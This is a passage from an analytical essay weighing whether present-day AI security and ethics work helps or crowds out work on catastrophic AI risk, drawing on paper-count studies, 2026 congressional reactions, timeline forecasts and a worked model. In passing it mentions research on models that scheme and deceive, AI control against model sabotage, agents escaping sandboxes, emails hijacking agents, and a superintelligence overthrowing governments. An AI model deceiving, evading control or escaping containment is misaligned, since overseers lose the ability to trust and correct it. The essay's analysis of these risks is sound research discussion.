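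Open hostility is rare. About 1.5% of ethics papers confront safety research, for instance by arguing that fears about losing control of AI depend on AI working better than it really does. Only 0.3% of safety papers confront ethics research. Safety papers also more often try to bridge the gap (2.1% against 1.2%). These percentages are based on small numbers of papers and difficult judgements. The researchers checked 272 papers and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the check wasn't fully independent.

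The study's most useful result on transfer is that about 20% of disengaged papers deal with robustness, while none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones do. When researchers discuss the other field, they mostly argue about values and governance. The security work that seems most likely to carry over to more capable AI is done by people who don't discuss the dispute at all.

Researchers can adopt methods from another field without much discussion between the two, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields work on jailbreaks, data poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning. Researchers extended unlearning from privacy law to weapons knowledge because it looked useful, and the two sides didn't first have to agree on which danger mattered more. But when the two groups don't talk, they may miss conflicts between their methods. One paper in the collection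 proves that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be either alone, so a company that improves its privacy protection may be making its security problem harder.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the data raised the share of same-field collaborations from 83% to 91%, so the links depend on a fairly small group of people.

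Yet about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many researchers are harder to assign to one field than the headline figure implies. Two groups of researchers can also work separately without competing. Testing for competition requires checking whether one field shrinks as the other grows.

### Counting papers

*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Silva and Serena Oduro, provides such a check. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model assigned each paper to one main subject based on its title and abstract.

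Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. Because ethics' share also grew, safety must have gained most of its share from other kinds of AI research. At the general AI conferences, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%, which hints at competition. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not become so popular, and paper counts can't rule that out.

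Silva's main concern was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and it almost never does. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities in its abstract. Research on racial harm grew only as fast as ethics research, and more than half of it appeared at three small ethics conferences. These findings don't support the hope that the boom in safety research would benefit everyone affected by AI.

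The study also found very little research on the catastrophes that people usually mention when they argue for AI safety. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, had one of four subjects as their main topic:

- scheming and deception by models (14)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
- AI control, meaning safeguards against sabotage by the model itself (2)
- biological risks (1)

By comparison, 422 papers were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 127 were about robustness to hostile input. On the ethics side, 949 were about privacy. If these counts are a fair guide, researchers put far more effort into present-day security and privacy than into catastrophic scenarios, which fits the complaint that work on present problems crowds out work on later ones.

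But the count of 28 depends heavily on which topics are included. Silva's list has separate entries for scalable oversight, or research on supervising models that are better than people at a task (113 papers); the theory of how agents behave (37); monitoring (18); and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (3). Someone worried about losing control of AI would probably include all of these, which raises the total to 199, or 9%. Adding the 761 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, brings the total to 960, or 44%. Many interpretability researchers hope to catch a deceptive model by examining its internal workings, though others simply want to know how models work.

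The study of conference papers also misses some of this research because it excludes preprints, workshops and company reports, and developers usually publish tests of dangerous capabilities in their own reports. It also counts a small experiment the same as a project that occupied a laboratory for a year. The count shows what researchers chose to write about, but not whether a paper on jailbreaks reduced the risk of catastrophe or what its authors would have studied if jailbreaks had not existed.

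### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

Concern about extinction rose so suddenly in September 2026 that the reaction in Congress was something like a natural experiment. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

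Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Moran wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish.

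None of these proposals had a vote scheduled. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the election, and the only AI measure its leaders planned to bring to the floor was a narrow bill on data centres. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) had already reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

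The data-centre bill kept its place on the agenda despite the extinction warnings. It dealt with a problem that voters could already see, so it should have been in danger if such warnings pushed out present concerns. There is also little sign that the bill pushed out work on extinction risk. It took up floor time, but the House's leaders had shown no interest in a broader law on AI, so they probably wouldn't have given that time to a kill switch. The main obstacle was that the people who controlled the timetable didn't consider a kill switch urgent.

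This has obvious faults as an experiment. A week is too short for Congress to change course, and an election was coming. The warnings also followed a summer of news about AI models hacking real companies, so some members may have been reacting to those incidents more than to Coxon. Five weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission issued subpoenas covering both security incidents and privacy policies. The agency had begun its investigation before anyone had heard of Coxon, so the subpoenas may not show one worry helping the other, as they appear to.

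The clearest sign of limited attention came from a senior Democrat on an existing House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously. This member thought Coxon was wrong but supported a select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn a lot about AI when the new committee could "do that work for me". If other members reasoned the same way, a committee created because of fears about extinction could leave fewer people elsewhere in Congress who understood AI well enough to write a good privacy or security law.

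## How much time there is to build up

Most capacity takes years to become useful. Congressional staff who start learning about AI this winter will be much more useful in 2030 than in 2027, and a new agency takes years to hire people, who then take years to get good at the job. By contrast, a safeguard on a model's weights helps as soon as somebody installs it. People who agree about transfer and displacement can therefore still disagree about the value of present-day work because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

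### What the council assumed in 2016

The council thought general AI was at least decades away and said that private-sector experts agreed. Obama talked about "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". But in a later passage, which MIRI reproduced, the council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. 2040 was then 24 years away, so the survey only just fits "at least decades". Anyone who gives even odds by 2040 should also give some chance to 2030, and the council's policy advice made little allowance for that.

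The council asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close. Some suggested watching for AI that could handle broader tasks, such as a robot that did all the housework as well as a person. Others suggested watching for a single method that worked in many fields, or a system that could apply what it learned in one field to another. Language models now write code, translate and answer medical questions using much the same method, but no robot does all the housework, so a government relying on that sign would not yet have had a warning.

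### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the models' combined benchmark score had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

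METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. With an overall speedup of 1.9 times, that implies AI alone has made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. If the true overall speedup is 1.1 times, AI alone has made progress only 1.08 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project took the 1.7 seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

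Most of the other extrapolations gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Early in 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", as quoted in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised that figure to 75%. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's central estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)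 reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". The big jump came less than three months later. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but nobody can plan the building of an agency around dates that change this quickly.

Others now expect superintelligence soon, though not all in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think it may arrive as soon as next year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defended a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI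 researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. They disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more chips or more real-world data, by finding better ways to use what it has. In the extreme case, this feedback loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such an explosion is too weak, and puts the chance of one that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even 20% is high enough for the world to need a plan.

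People with short timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately than people with long ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and it would have been reasonable to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18. The next forecasts may not be too slow as well, but this record means that assuming a long wait isn't automatically the cautious choice.

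More data may not settle the matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history and technological change than on technical facts. It has a point about the long-running dispute, but several people changed their forecasts within days because of METR's measurement.

The forecasts also describe different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when somebody builds a certain kind of AI, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last is the deadline for building capacity. It could come before the full automation that Erdil forecasts, because an AI might take control long before it could do every job. It could also come well after somebody builds a superhuman AI researcher, if companies keep the system contained.

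### When to work on a future risk

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether people should work on a distant danger now or wait. One reason to wait is what he calls near-sightedness. People can't see a distant problem clearly, so they may work on the wrong risk, on the wrong part of the right one, or on something others would have done anyway. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

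People working on today's security problems also struggle to predict which problems will matter later. In 2016 a researcher who made image classifiers resistant to altered photographs couldn't have known that ten years later the urgent problem would be emails that hijack AI agents. A lawyer drafting rules for customer databases had little reason to think about what a language model memorises. But the more robust classifier protected people who used it in 2016, even if it did nothing for anyone in 2026, whereas a defence against an imagined superintelligence protects nobody if its designers imagined the wrong thing.

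Ord's other considerations are mostly reasons to start early:

- **Course setting** means finding out that people are heading in the wrong direction and changing it. Suppose a government is designing a system for reporting data breaches. It can easily add AI agents that escape without leaking personal data while the forms are still in draft, but not once thousands of companies have built software around them.
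- **Self-improvement** means gaining skills or influence that last and need little upkeep. A security engineer's habit of looking for loopholes lasts for a career. Knowledge of this year's attack tools doesn't.
- **Growth** means using work now to get more work later, for example by recruiting people who recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of this could produce a hundred later ones, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

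Governments have trouble meeting the condition about upkeep. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the US government to rebuild its expertise. An agency that hires privacy engineers in one administration and loses them in the next has less capacity to help avoid a later catastrophe than one would expect from its founding law.

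Money growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A field growing at 20% a year doubles in about four years, which is soon enough for a danger in 2040 but too late for one in 2027.

Ord was less sure about another reason to start early, which is that some work has to happen in sequence. For the new encryption standards, for example, cryptographers had to propose new methods and other people had to spend years attacking them before companies could begin to switch. Ten times as many cryptographers could not have done all of that in the final year.

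These considerations led Ord to recommend building general-purpose resources first, such as money and political influence, and doing specialist work later. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If superintelligence might arrive in one to four years, the same reasoning favours specialist work now. Researchers can study the systems that companies are deploying, so they can foresee the dangers better than they could in 2014, and they would have much less time to recruit people. On that timeline, testing whether a current model can escape its sandbox is late-stage work on the danger from superintelligence as well as present-day security work.

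In a more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for this uncertainty with a mix of different kinds of work.

### Why the early scenario deserves extra effort

A year after Ord's first essay, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) to concentrate on the possibility that AI comes early, even if that is unlikely. Many people will be able to work on a danger that is 50 years away, but only people working now can do anything about one that is close.

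He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. Because nobody knew how hard AI safety was, he assumed that each doubling of the total effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. An extra researcher is then worth 50 times as much on a problem that will get 20 researchers in all as on one that will get 1,000. The value of an hour spent on the soon scenario, divided by the value of an hour spent on the later one, comes to

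(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total later effort ÷ total soon effort).

"Relevance" allows for near-sightedness. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each part, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable.

In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done now attracts more work, which keeps growing until the deadline. That favours the later scenario, because the work has longer to grow. This model gave 0.66, meaning that work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded only weakly that people should do more about AI arriving soon. The estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with everybody's lowest numbers and 153 with everybody's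 highest.

He also suspected that fear of embarrassment discourages people from working on early scenarios. If AI probably won't come soon, anyone who spends 20 years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards.

His definition of "soon" was partly arbitrary, and he invited readers to change it. If "soon" now means before 2029, Erdil's 20% gives a ratio of at least 0.25 (20% for soon to at most 80% for later), slightly higher than the 2015 ratio of 0.22. So even someone with Erdil's doubts has a reason to put substantial effort into the next two years, provided the other two ratios are still about right.

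For security, this means choosing work that finishes in time. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. Better security at that company would help in 2027, but a new university course in AI security wouldn't produce its first graduates until about 2030. Extra work also helps more where fewer people are already working. Banks and software firms already pay for a lot of ordinary security, so another hour of it adds little, while far fewer people work on containing a model that is already inside a company's network.

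On the privacy side, developers could within months limit what their own models know about dangerous viruses, if the methods work. Training regulators to inspect those models would take much longer. Cotton-Barratt recommended working on the two scenarios separately rather than looking for one strategy that handles both well, but the council expected almost the same policies to suit either.

### A worked example

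The inequality in the first section, *t* + *c* > *d*, treats capacity as a single lump. To include time, suppose that a unit of present-day work builds capacity worth *g* in each of the *T* years before the deadline. It also displaces a share *d* of a unit of direct work, which would have been worth *n*. The present-day work helps on balance when

*t* + *gT* > *dn*.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Let *n* = 1 be the value of an hour of direct work on preventing catastrophe. Let *t* = 0.2, meaning that an hour spent hardening a chatbot against attackers, for example, does a fifth as much to prevent catastrophe. Let *g* = 0.1, meaning that the skills and institutions left by that hour are worth another tenth of an hour of direct work each year.

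If *d* = 1, the whole hour would otherwise have gone to direct work, as when an alignment researcher moves to a product security team. The present-day work then helps only if 0.2 + 0.1*T* exceeds 1, which happens after 8 years. If *d* = 0.2, most of the effort comes from people who would never have worked on catastrophic risk, such as a bank's security staff. Transfer alone then offsets the lost direct work, so the present-day work helps for any positive *T*. The evidence on displacement is thin, but it makes a low *d* more plausible than *d* = 1 for most present-day work.

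If a fix makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous systems forward, transfer can be negative. With *t* = −0.3 and *d* = 0, the work displaces nothing but does harm at first, and its capacity takes 3 years to make up for that harm.

The table shows the balance, *t* + *gT* − *dn*, for some of the dates that people have proposed.

| Years left | Displaces direct work fully (*d* = 1) | Displaces little (*d* = 0.2) | Speeds up AI (*t* = −0.3, *d* = 0) |
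|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a 2027 deadline) | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 (a 2028 deadline) | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 14 (Erdil's 2040) | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| 24 (2040, seen from 2016) | +1.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 |

All three kinds of work help if there are 24 years to go, so on these numbers the council could ignore displacement and acceleration. With one or two years left, only the work that displaces little still helps, and less than it would have in 2016.

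Someone who thinks 2 years and 14 years are equally likely expects 8 years on average, which is the break-even point when *d* = 1. But using the average assumes that help is equally valuable in both cases. If Cotton-Barratt is right that help is worth more when there is little time, this person should prefer direct work.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Capacity decays. If staff leave and skills go out of date, so that each year's benefit is a tenth smaller than the last, the 8 years become more than 15. If the benefit shrinks by more than an eighth each year, the work never breaks even.
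- Capacity can also grow. If each year's benefit is 20% larger than the last, because trained people train others, the 8 years fall to a little over 5.
- Direct work builds capacity too. An alignment researcher gains skills and trains students, so *g* should count only what present-day work adds beyond that.
- Direct work may be near-sighted. If it is worth only a tenth as much as it would be later, *n* is 0.1 and present-day work helps immediately, even with *d* = 1. But near-sightedness would probably lower *t* as well.
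- Present-day work protects people now, which the inequality ignores because it counts only the effect on catastrophe.

It also treats *T* as fixed, although companies and governments can change it. With these numbers, a two-year pause would add 0.2 to the value of each unit of present-day work, the same amount that transfers directly. The pause would add nothing if the agencies stopped hiring and the engineers stopped working during those two years.
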